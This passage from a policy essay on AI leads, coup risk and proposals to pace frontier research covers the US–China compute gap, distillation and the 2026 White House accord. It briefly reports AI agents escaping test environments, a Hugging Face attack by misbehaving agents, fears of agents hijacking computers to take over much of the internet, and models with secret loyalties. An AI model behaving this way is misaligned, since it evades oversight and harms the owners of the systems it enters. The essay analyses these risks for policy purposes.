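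Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also propose rules for AI systems themselves. A military system might obey lawful orders from the chain of command but refuse to help anyone seize power. This would partly restore the protection that disobedient soldiers provide today. But whoever controls the training can remove the rule, so the government would need to ensure that no single person could secretly change a system's instructions.

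They also propose buying AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Someone who secretly controlled one company's models would then control only part of the armed forces, and the other companies' models could help look for hidden loyalties. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly recommend that many parties keep access to the most advanced AI, and that democratic countries spread data centres and chip production among themselves.

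Using several AI suppliers works only if they are independent and roughly equal in capability. Two companies that train on each other's outputs or hire the same contractors could end up with the same flaw. In a fast takeoff, a company six months ahead might sell a system that its competitors' models could not usefully inspect. Having several suppliers would also give little protection against a president who openly demanded loyalty from all of them. For that, the country would need courts and legislators able to forbid the demand, and companies willing to refuse it.

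Outside auditors could examine the models and the records of how a company trained them. The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack shows that such access can be useful, but also how much a company can control it. OpenAI gave the investigators more than a thousand complete records of agents' actions and reasoning. It also set the dates they could cover and had the right to remove confidential information from their report, although they say the report discloses any removal important to their conclusions. The investigators had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI tools they describe as "often-unreliable". A reader commenting online on *Brief independent investigation* criticised OpenAI's terms as extremely restrictive. The reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after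 a plane crash, and suggested that the law should require this after serious incidents.

Audits are also slow. The agents' activity on the board had fallen sharply by the end of 13 July, and the investigators published more than six weeks later, on 26 August. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR as saying that a full inquiry into why agents misbehaved could take weeks or months. A shorter inquiry could establish basic facts sooner. A two-month audit is too slow to stop a coup that is already under way, though it can still keep a model out of an army that agrees to wait for it.

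### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the meeting but did not sign.

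The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, particularly for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry, and to keep them out of computer systems they are not meant to enter. An internal team is to check that these controls work, an independent outside auditor is to assess them, and both are to report to a committee of independent board members.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no one can enforce it in court. Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* quotes him as saying the companies understand "they have to self-police". In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

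CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies have since accepted some deadlines. At a meeting on 3 December, they agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of the month. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and said they would aim to have the board committee meet by then. These deadlines make it easier to check whether a company has kept its promise, but they do not create a penalty for breaking it.

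*White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that the accord leaves open whether Congress should turn the commitments into law, saying only that this may make sense over time. Congress is already considering the FRONTIER Act, which contains many of the same principles, including outside evaluation. California has passed laws on approving AI auditors, and Illinois requires safety audits. The firm also warns that the accord's regular meetings to set common standards could raise problems under competition law, since plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development.

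The accord could help prevent another incident like the one at Hugging Face, because it covers models that break into other systems. It is less suited to preventing a coup. An auditor might find a secret loyalty while checking a model's behaviour, but the published terms do not mention loyalties or limit what a company's leaders may do with their best models. The board committee is also a weak check where the chief executive controls most of the shareholders' votes, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta.

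The accord doesn't limit the government's own use of AI either, although one of the main dangers Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe is a president replacing officials with loyal AI systems. In October, Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. He appointed all four officials who lead it.

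## How long are leads in AI now, and could automated research lengthen them?

Most published estimates put the American lead over China in AI at three to nine months. That is much shorter than the years it would probably take to build the equipment to defeat nuclear deterrence, but it would be ample time for a coup and perhaps for a large cyberattack.

### How researchers measure the gap

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. To measure the gap on a given day, its researchers take the best Chinese model so far and find when the best American model last scored no higher, counting scores within one point as equal. By this method, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months between 2023 and late 2025, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first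 beat GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. Every model at the frontier (the most capable in existence at the time) was American.

The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls this a backward-looking gap. A forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level, which is what "lead" means in the basic condition. The two are equal only if the follower keeps up the leader's past pace. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so seven months are worth about 8 points:

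14 × 7/12 ≈ 8

A follower that also gains 14 points a year will close that gap in seven months. If a chip shortage halves its pace, closing the gap will take 14 months.

Many other estimates compare closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download. This is a rough substitute for comparing the United States and China, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open and the best American ones are closed. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models have been an average of four months behind since January 2026, and have scored 8 points lower. At the usual rate of 14 points a year, they would need about seven months to gain 8 points, so the four-month figure may understate the lead.

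Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US* reports a similar estimate of 4.4 months from Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. Mozilla also calculated that the length of tasks open models can complete was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends had continued, open models would have caught up in about 11 months. However, Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its estimate applies to models running on large hosted systems. The best open model that fits on a single server was further behind.

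AISI measured a narrower skill, hacking. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that in AISI's study the best Chinese open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The tests included finding security flaws, analysing encryption and carrying out longer attacks without help, according to *Kinas AI-utvecklare knappar in*, from the Swedish news site Dagens PS. The results are weak evidence of who is ahead in designing sensors or missiles. But hacking is the military use that needs the least manufacturing, so a short lead matters more there than in most other fields.

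Developers sometimes rate their own models more favorably than outside evaluators do. Moonshot, a Chinese company, presented its Kimi K3 model as comparable to the best American ones, but an expert interviewed by the Council on Foreign Relations cites a joint American and British government assessment that put it about six months behind in hacking.

The most recent figures suggest that the gap between American and Chinese models has stopped shrinking. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Epoch AI found the Chinese model GLM 5.3 to be six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. It adds that the gap could grow to nine months as the United States makes it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad and copy American models. Nobody has yet measured a gap that long between the newest models.

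### Models the public has not seen

All these comparisons use public release dates, but a developer can use a model inside the company for months before releasing it. The newsletter ChinaTalk argues that Anthropic and OpenAI often do this with their best models, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

ChinaTalk estimates that the true American lead in AI is about two months longer than the gap between public releases. Suppose an American company finishes a model in January and releases it in April, while a Chinese company finishes an equally good model in October and releases it in November. The releases are seven months apart, but the Chinese company was nine months behind. The two-month figure is a personal estimate that outsiders cannot easily check, because companies rarely say when a model was ready. The months before release matter for a decisive advantage because the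 developer can already use the model for research or hacking, and rivals may not know that it exists.

A company's lead is also much shorter than its country's, because its nearest rival is usually another American company. In Epoch AI's data for February to April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 157, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 156 and Meta's Muse Spark scored 155. At 14 points a year, OpenAI was two or three months ahead of Google, and even that difference is within the margin of error. A company trying to dominate the world alone would have far less time than a government that could command all of these companies.

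### What a compute advantage is worth

ChinaTalk also describes an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, of how long the American lead would be if China could not copy. The top American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, this should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, lets Chinese developers make up about half of that lead. That leaves about 6.5 months, which is close to the gap that Epoch measured.

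A ratio of 16 is four doublings. If every doubling of compute is worth the same amount of time, the estimate implies:

13 months / 4 doublings = 3.25 months per doubling

Recovering 6.5 months is then equivalent to two doublings of compute, or four times as much. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* likewise compares distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

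Other sources give lower ratios, mainly because they count different things. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage at 9 to 1 between the two countries, but at about 3.5 to 1 between a leading American developer and its Chinese counterpart. War on the Rocks puts the American share of the world's high-end AI compute at about three-quarters and China's at 15 per cent, a ratio of 5 to 1. The last column of the table applies the rule of 3.25 months per doubling to each ratio.

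| Compute ratio | What it compares | Source | Implied lead without copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 to 1 | Top American and Chinese developers, including rented chips | ChinaTalk | 13 months |
| 9 to 1 | The two countries | Parrack | 10 months |
| 5 to 1 | The two countries' shares of high-end compute | War on the Rocks | 7.5 months |
| 3.5 to 1 | One leading developer in each country | Parrack | 6 months |

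How important copying seems depends on which ratio is used. At 16 to 1, the actual lead is about half the expected one, and copying is a natural explanation for the shortfall. At 3.5 to 1, the difference in compute by itself would produce roughly the actual gap, which leaves little for copying to explain. The institute also based its 6.5-month estimate of distillation's effect on few experiments, so that estimate is much less certain than the measured gap.

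Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, estimate that the United States hosted around 75 per cent of high-performance AI compute in 2025. But counting chips by location leaves out of China's total those that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia, Singapore and elsewhere. 80,000 Hours describes four Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia with their training data on hard drives in their suitcases, because sending it over the internet could have taken months.

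The United States and China are much further apart in making chips than in using them. The Hudson Institute cites an estimate that in 2026 the United States would produce the equivalent of 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips, 43 to 111 times as many as the 62,000 to 160,000 from the Chinese company Huawei. China therefore depends heavily on American chips, which 80,000 Hours expects to supply about two-thirds of its compute by the end of 2027. If Washington closed the remaining routes by which China gets these chips, the gap in compute could gradually widen towards the gap in chip production, and the American lead might lengthen even if American research went no faster.

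### How followers catch up

ChinaTalk compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who rides close behind the leader and so meets less wind. The best documented way for AI developers to benefit from following is distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. American companies use more than half of their compute on reinforcement learning and related methods, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task repeatedly, and training strengthens whatever worked. Distillation lets a follower skip much of this trial and error. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own strongest model, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent.

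A follower can also aim distillation at the skills it wants by choosing its prompts accordingly (CNAS 2026). In February 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Chinese companies had held about 16 million exchanges with its models. ChinaTalk reports that about 13 million of them came from one company, MiniMax, which focused on programming. By September, Anthropic had counted more than 180 million messages that five Chinese firms had collected in five months.

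Published ideas spread more widely, and rivals can get them without deception. An article for the Modern War Institute at West Point contrasts AI with nuclear weapons. The physics of the bomb has been in textbooks for decades, but enriched uranium is scarce, and only nine countries have built one. In AI, companies and universities publish many of the central methods, and chips are on general sale. The article concludes that rivals can now reproduce a breakthrough within months or even weeks. This may be true of ideas, but the lags measured by Epoch and AISI suggest that building an equally good model from them takes longer.

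Researchers spread unpublished knowledge when they change jobs or gossip. Epoch AI notes that a competitor's success can also help other laboratories see where to put their effort. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, even though public information was limited. The movement of researchers between the United States and China may matter less than it did. The Modern War Institute cites figures showing that top AI researchers have become less likely to move between countries, and that almost half of the DeepSeek R1 paper's authors had studied only in China. Researchers can move much more easily between companies in the same city, which may be one reason American developers have such short leads over one another.

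Followers also pay less for training data. Frontier companies buy new datasets and automatically scored practice tasks, which the sellers often offer to others months later. In a hypothetical example from ChinaTalk, a follower waits, buys the same training for a tenth of the price, and can spend the savings on chips. The Institute for Progress estimate covers only distillation, so China's total gain from following could be more than 6.5 months.

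Stealing a model's weights would be much faster than any of these, and the thief would also get abilities the owner had never shown publicly. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if a rival can take most of it overnight. He is right about the lead in software, but a thief with a ninth of the compute could run far fewer copies of the stolen model.

### Whether developers have cut off distillation

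Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning from users and look for accounts that seem to be collecting training data. Anthropic says early evidence suggests these measures have cut the data harvested by 90 to 99 per cent. OpenAI says testers trying to recover hidden reasoning now succeed less than 1 per cent of the time, down from 54 per cent. Hindustan Times reports that the measures might cost Anthropic 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue, which suggests the company takes the problem seriously.

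Both companies are reporting on their own defences, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around them. Even a large cut could leave a lot of data. If Chinese companies previously collected 180 million messages in five months, a 90 per cent cut would still leave them 18 million in the next five, more than the total that caused alarm in February. A 99 per cent cut would leave 1.8 million. Those messages would be less useful without the model's reasoning, but a follower that chose its questions carefully might still learn a good deal from them.

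ChinaTalk describes several ways followers can keep training on the outputs of leading models. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign addresses, and some also sell their customers' conversations as training data. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and other models improved a great deal when trained on the reconstructed reasoning. Programming ability is especially hard to protect because customers have to see the code and the steps the model took to write it, and a follower can check the code by running it.

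### Does any lead last?

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* claims that AI leads erode quickly, citing a comparison in which the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months.

That figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Two models that both approach full marks on a test will have similar scores, even if one is much better at harder work. Epoch's index also shows that American models stayed ahead throughout the years when the gap was supposedly collapsing. Chinese developers matched each American model within months, but American developers had released a better one by then.

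The argument still holds for any single capability. If rivals match a new hacking model in six months, its owner has six months to use it unopposed, however many better models follow. A permanent six-month lead provides a series of such opportunities, but each one helps the leader achieve dominance only if the leader can do something irreversible before it ends.

A follower also can't easily pass a leader it is copying. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that Zhang Yiming, the founder of the Chinese company ByteDance, has banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to a Chinese news outlet, he thought distillation could keep closing the gap but would make it hard to get ahead. If many Chinese developers followed his example, their models might fall further behind at first but depend less on American progress. The next section discusses what Chinese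 developers would do if American companies slowed down.

### What automated research would change

Recursive self-improvement could make a lead of a few months much more valuable. Suppose AI systems can take over most AI research once they pass some threshold of ability, and research then goes three times faster. The leader passes the threshold six months before its rival. While the rival covers the remaining distance at the old pace, the leader makes 18 months' worth of progress:

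6 months × 3 = 18 months

On Epoch's index, 18 months of progress at the recent rate is about 21 points, the gap between GPT-4 and o3, which OpenAI released two years later. A six-month lead today is worth 7 points. If research went ten times faster during a six-month lead, the leader would make five years' worth of progress before its rival reached the threshold.

If the rival then goes three times faster too, it will cover those 18 months' worth in six months. The lead in time will be what it was before, as with Kokotajlo's two cars. But a rival with fewer chips may not be able to go as fast. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times as much compute might make research 1.9 times faster when both sides have equally good AI. The gain is smaller than the compute advantage because many researchers working in parallel get in one another's way or have to wait for earlier results. At that rate the rival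 would need about 11 months:

6 months × 1.9 ≈ 11 months

Automated research could increase a developer's lead in time as well as in capability. Today a developer with fewer chips can partly make up for the shortage with talented people. If AI systems do the research, the developer with more chips will also have more researchers.

Copying makes it harder for automated research to lengthen a lead. AI research is largely programming, and according to ChinaTalk, programming is where Chinese companies have copied most and are closest to the Americans. A rival six months behind in general might reach the threshold for automated research only three months late. The leader would then gain nine months' worth of progress before the rival reached it, instead of 18. But a leader that kept its research models to itself would give rivals nothing to distil, and they would have to rely on theft, leaks and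 their own ideas.

Epoch AI's index does not yet show AI progress speeding itself up. Epoch found that growth in the index sped up by about 90 per cent in April 2024, but this roughly coincided with the arrival of models trained to reason at length and with heavier spending on reinforcement learning. Since September 2024 the frontier has risen at a steady rate, whereas a strong feedback loop should make it accelerate. Automation may still have had an effect, because each new point may be harder to gain than the last, and AI may be doing more of the work needed to keep the rate steady. The index also measures finished models, so any acceleration inside a company would appear only when the company released the results.

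Automation has also caused delays. Parrack reports that OpenAI lost weeks to months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release after its agents repeatedly escaped from their test environments. For a company only two or three months ahead of its nearest competitor, one such delay could erase its lead.

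## Does slowing frontier research make a decisive lead less likely?

Parrack defines pacing as deliberately keeping frontier AI research below its maximum speed while continuing to deploy AI. It is a precaution against the possibility that automated research makes a lead of a few months worth years of progress. A government might pace research by capping the compute that developers spend on it. But slower research can give the leader more time as well as its rivals, so the effect depends on who slows down and on what continues at its old speed.

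### Three ways to slow down

In an invented example, where only the lead resembles a real figure, a country makes a breakthrough 7 months before its nearest rival can. The country needs 9 more months to turn the breakthrough into dominance, with 5 months of research followed by 4 of construction. The rival will have the same capability after 7 months, so the lead is not decisive.

If the leader alone slows its research to a third of its former speed, its 5 months of research become 15, and conversion takes 19 months. The rival still needs 7 months to match the breakthrough, so the leader is even further from a decisive advantage. But the rival also gains on the leader by two-thirds of a month each month, draws level after 10.5 months and then pulls ahead. If the leader stays slow for too long, the rival may gain a decisive advantage of its own.

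If everyone's research slows threefold, the rival needs 21 months to catch up instead of 7. The leader's research takes 15 months instead of 5, but construction still takes 4, so the leader finishes in 19 months, before the rival catches up. A lead that was harmless at full speed becomes decisive because the slowdown triples the lead but lengthens only the research part of turning the breakthrough into an advantage.

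Copying could prevent this, because spying, distillation and researchers changing jobs do not necessarily slow down when research does. If copying lets the rival catch up in 12 months instead of 21, the leader again has too little time to turn its breakthrough into a decisive advantage.

| Who slows down | Lead (months) | Conversion (months) | Decisive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 7 | 5 + 4 = 9 | No |
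| The leader alone | 7 | 15 + 4 = 19 | No |
| Everyone | 21 | 15 + 4 = 19 | Yes |
| Everyone, but copying continues | 12 | 15 + 4 = 19 | No |

In general, if everyone slows by a factor of *s* and nobody copies, the lead is decisive when:

s × lead > s × research + construction

With the numbers above, that happens at any slowdown greater than twofold, but it cannot happen if the research part of conversion takes at least as long as the lead.

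Slowing everyone equally can also remove a decisive advantage. Suppose the leader is 7 months ahead and needs only 4 months of research and 2 of construction to turn a breakthrough into a decisive advantage. At full speed, it finishes one month before its rival catches up. If research slows threefold, it needs 14 months, which is too long if copying lets the rival catch up in 12. Without copying, the rival needs 21 months, so the leader still finishes seven months before the rival catches up.

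Rivals can also respond without catching up. If a rival can put its missiles on trucks within a year, whatever happens in AI research, it can finish before a 19-month conversion is complete. But if its countermeasure depends on its own AI research, the countermeasure slows down too. Slowing everyone's research equally therefore helps only to the extent that diffusion and response do not slow down as well.

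The third option is for the leader to slow down until others catch up, after which everyone continues at a common pace. In the example, the leader could stop for 7 months. This would remove the lead directly, but the leader would have to give up what it had been racing for and trust its rival to slow down afterwards. A leader with more chips would also pull ahead again unless the common pace limited it.

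The example assumes that construction takes the same time however good AI is. If better AI also speeds up construction, slowing AI will slow both parts of the conversion. If everything took three times as long, conversion would take 27 months and the lead would last 21, so equal slowing would be harmless even without copying. The danger is greatest when the remaining work is ordinary building that a government can do with the AI it already has.

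### The letter and the two essays

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). Amodei and two other Anthropic founders signed. The signers want the means to slow down if it ever becomes necessary, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Their purposes, according to a passage quoted by Reece (2026), are to address emerging risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight.

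The signers turned to the government because the companies face a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company might prefer that all of them slow down but each loses by doing it alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the signers acknowledge this, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording. The leading American companies are two or three months apart, so a leader that cut its research speed to a third while the others kept going would lose its lead in three to four and a half months.

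In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thezvi quotes one of the signers, Dean Ball, as saying that he and most of the signers he knows mean a temporary slowdown, to a rate of progress still much faster than today's. In other words, they would limit the acceleration they expect from automated research.

Amodei (2026) went further that September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly, for two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown him what a large group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet through a network of hijacked computers. In 2023 he had seen little point in slowing down, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling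 stronger ones. By 2026 he thought that even an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

He proposed three steps, not necessarily in strict order. First, each company would let outside evaluators work inside it with employee-like access, so they could report incidents and check how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and OpenAI followed. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress", with government help where competition law stood in the way. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

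*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the plan into five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. According to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), Amodei wants the law to set a wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has voluntarily begun with 14 days. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) adds that a qualified agency could extend the legal wait, and that Anthropic exempts safety research from its voluntary one.

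The delay would build up over successive models. The mathematician Olle Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude, Anthropic's model, might separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of ability. At that number, the waits would total:

- 6 × 14 days = 84 days, or 12 weeks
- 6 × 60 to 90 days = 360 to 540 days, or roughly 12 to 18 months

Only the legal version comes close to the extra year or two Amodei hopes for. If companies trained smaller models more often, the same rule would produce a longer total delay, so they would have a reason to release fewer, larger improvements.

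Fist, Khan and colleagues describe a narrower form of pacing in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They are unsure whether the benefits of slowing down outweigh the drawbacks. If slowing down becomes necessary, they want the government to set thresholds at which automated research would pose severe risks. A company that crossed a threshold would then have an incentive to move chips and staff from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI.

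### Safety or concentration of power

The letter and Amodei's plan aim mainly to keep AI under control and make it harder to misuse, by buying time for testing and security. Narrowing the leader's advantage over its rivals is a separate aim, and Amodei's policy towards China aims for the opposite. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes him as wanting to keep the lead of democracies over autocracies "as large as possible". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the means he supports, including limits on sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, better protection against theft and measures against unauthorised distillation. Anthropic had already published two scenarios for 2028, and in the one it prefers, the United States defends its advantage in compute by much the same methods.

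Amodei believes that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, so he wants a larger lead to allow a longer slowdown. But the measures that protect the lead also stop copying. In the worked example, they would move a world where everyone has slowed down from the last row of the table, where the lead is 12 months, towards the row above, where it is 21 months and decisive. Slowing down would make AI safer to build, but it would also give the leading country longer to use it unopposed.

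Embedded evaluators are the part of Amodei's plan most likely to help with both problems. Outside evaluators working within a company might notice a secret loyalty in its models, or learn about a powerful system before its release, which would let others start responding earlier. How much they help depends on what they may see and whom they may tell. thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

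One of Fist and colleagues' five criteria for any policy is that it should not create a regulatory system that someone could misuse, for instance to concentrate power in a few companies. Another is that it should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and preferably speed it up. The worked example supports this combination of slower research and undiminished diffusion within a single country. However, Fist and colleagues also recommend extending the American lead over China, to gain time for managing risks and influence in negotiations.

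### Can the United States afford to slow down?

Parrack assumes the safety case for pacing holds and examines only how much pacing would weaken the United States in its rivalry with China. He concludes that the loss would be tolerable, because the country's real advantage is its lead of several years in compute rather than its lead of a few months in research.

His argument depends on his estimate that a leading American company's 3.5-fold advantage in compute makes its research only about 1.9 times as fast as its Chinese counterpart's, since research can be only partly done in parallel. That is close to the square root of 3.5, which is 1.87. If the square root is a fair guide at other ratios too, giving up compute costs surprisingly little speed:

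| American compute for research, compared with the Chinese rival's | Research speed compared with the rival's |
|---|---|
| 3.5 times | 1.9 times |
| 2 times | 1.4 times |
| The same | The same |

Parrack suggests that the United States could spend about twice as much as China on research and use the rest for safety and security. On the figures above, a company doing this would give up 43 per cent of its research compute but only about a quarter of its speed, and its lead over its rival would still grow.

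The United States could also deploy far more AI. Parrack calculates that if China put half of its compute into research and the United States merely matched it, the Americans would have about 17 times as much left for everything else:

(9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 17

This treats American research as a single project. If four companies each matched the Chinese effort separately, the ratio would be 14, which is still very large.

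He adds that pacing might not slow progress overall, just as a distance runner who starts steadily may finish sooner than one who sprints. He points to OpenAI's delays after its agents escaped, and to the more than 100 organisations it has had to notify that the agents may have misbehaved on their systems. But this evidence comes from one company during a bad year, and nobody knows how many of the failures a slower pace would have prevented.

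Parrack considers how the compute argument might fail. China could pool its chips in a national project while American companies went on competing. He partly answers this objection by estimating that each leading American company could match half of China's compute with a small fraction of its own. Export controls could also fail while the United States was holding back. If the Chinese company's compute tripled, the American company's compute advantage would fall from 3.5 times to about 1.2 times. By the square-root rule, its research would then be only 8 per cent faster, which would leave almost no lead to use for safety work.

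The remaining danger is that the United States might lose its lead by accident. A limit of twice China's research spending works only if the US government knows what China spends, and some Chinese projects may be secret. The frontier is also hard to locate. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure it, though he still prefers the idea of pacing to a pause. A government that adjusted the pace of research every few months based on uncertain test scores could easily slow it too much or too little.

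If Parrack is right, pacing would be safe for the United States but would do little to prevent it from dominating others. The country would keep its lead and use far more AI in its economy and armed forces. Moving chips from research to deployment could even shorten the construction part of conversion, which pacing does not slow. Parrack also wants to use the extra time to secure American companies against espionage, which would protect a dangerous model from theft but also block one of the main ways rivals catch up.

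### What Chinese developers would do

ChinaTalk argues that if the United States limited its companies' compute or their use of AI to automate research, Chinese developers would slow down too, even without an agreement between the two countries. Chinese developers rely on American companies for new models to distil, proven ideas to borrow and second-hand datasets to buy, and an American slowdown would leave them with fewer of each. Many people assume instead that Chinese developers would continue at the same rate and eventually take the lead.

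The Institute for Progress estimate of 3.25 months of lead per doubling of compute gives a rough idea of how much the lead would shrink. If American companies gave up half of their compute, their advantage would drop from 16:1 to 8:1, and their lead without copying would fall from 13 months to 9.75. If copying still closed half of that gap, the actual lead would be about 4.9 months instead of 6.5. If copying still closed the full 6.5 months, the lead would be 3.25 months. Either result fits ChinaTalk's conclusion that limits of this kind would take away a good part of the United States' lead but probably not all of it.

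Chinese researchers may not be able to make up the difference with cleverer methods. Epoch AI argues that a new method helps a developer with few chips catch up only if it helps that developer more than competitors with more chips. If both benefit equally, a tenfold gap in compute remains tenfold. ChinaTalk adds that American companies can run more experiments and also learn from Chinese innovations.

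Limits on automated research would be riskier than limits on compute. Halving a company's chips slows its research by a fairly predictable amount, but a company that refuses to automate gives up a speed-up of unknown size. If automation made research three times faster, a Chinese developer that used it could make faster progress than an American one that did not, despite having fewer chips. Chinese companies' past dependence on American models would then be a poor predictor of their progress, because their own AI systems would be supplying the ideas.

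A lead in applying AI may also matter more than a lead in models. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety rules would change the race too little to decide it, since a tenfold advantage in compute was worth a lead of one to two years. It describes a Chinese strategy of staying somewhat behind in models while putting weaker AI into robots, drones and missile systems sooner. Slower frontier research would not hinder that work.

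### Objections from Washington, Beijing and the industry

President Trump rejected the slowdown. Alberto quotes him in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* as saying "whoever wins AI wins". David Sacks, who used to lead Trump's AI policy, gave the reasoning in more detail. 80,000 Hours quotes him as saying that "every month counts" because the United States is only six to nine months ahead of China.

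Losing a month could matter greatly if the first country past some threshold gains a decisive advantage. The loss is small if the United States would remain five to eight months ahead and nothing irreversible can happen in that time. The United States also has ways to protect its lead other than going as fast as it can, since China depends on American chips and models.

Qian doubts that any lead would satisfy people who think as Sacks does. On a visit to Washington, Qian asked how large a lead would be enough to slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. When tests show China behind, people point to its other strengths, such as its engineers or its electricity supply. Qian considers these weak reasons for alarm during the period when pacing would happen. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. China generates about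 twice as much electricity as the United States, but extra power cannot replace the advanced chips China lacks.

If Qian is right, a policy of waiting for a comfortable lead before pacing means that pacing never starts. Meanwhile the lead keeps growing, and the policy sets no limit beyond which Washington would consider it a threat to everyone else. Beijing could already see the lead as decisive while Washington still considers it precarious.

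Chinese state media have objected to the plan on similar grounds, with Alberto quoting an accusation in the *Global Times*, a newspaper owned by the Chinese Communist Party, that Amodei is trying to curb China's development and uphold American "monopolistic hegemony". The complaint is self-serving, but the worked example partly supports it. Amodei wants China to coordinate on safety while the United States keeps restricting China's access to chips and blocking distillation. If the result were slower research everywhere and less copying, it would resemble the one row in the table where slowing down makes a lead decisive. China would have little reason to accept such terms without some assurance about how the leader would use its advantage.

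Other critics worry about power inside the United States. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that an unregulated race is dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Amodei's company was winning the race at the time and preparing to go public. According to the partisan website Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, argues that rules written for companies with large legal teams let those companies shut others out, and that Amodei has no plan for controlling the officials who could switch AI off.

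The criticism that these proposals entrench incumbents applies to some more than others. Audits and embedded evaluators cost a large company about as much as a small one, so they favour incumbents unless the law exempts smaller developers. A waiting period that applies only to models that advance the frontier slows the leaders and gives their competitors time to catch up. The coordination that Amodei wants between frontier companies is a greater danger. Companies that may legally agree on how fast to improve their products could also agree on how to divide the market, and a government that supervised all of them would be well placed to take control of them.

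Some critics think Amodei proposes far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He thinks that the driver should stop, and that Anthropic's 14-day wait is like slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85.

### What the pauses of 2026 stopped

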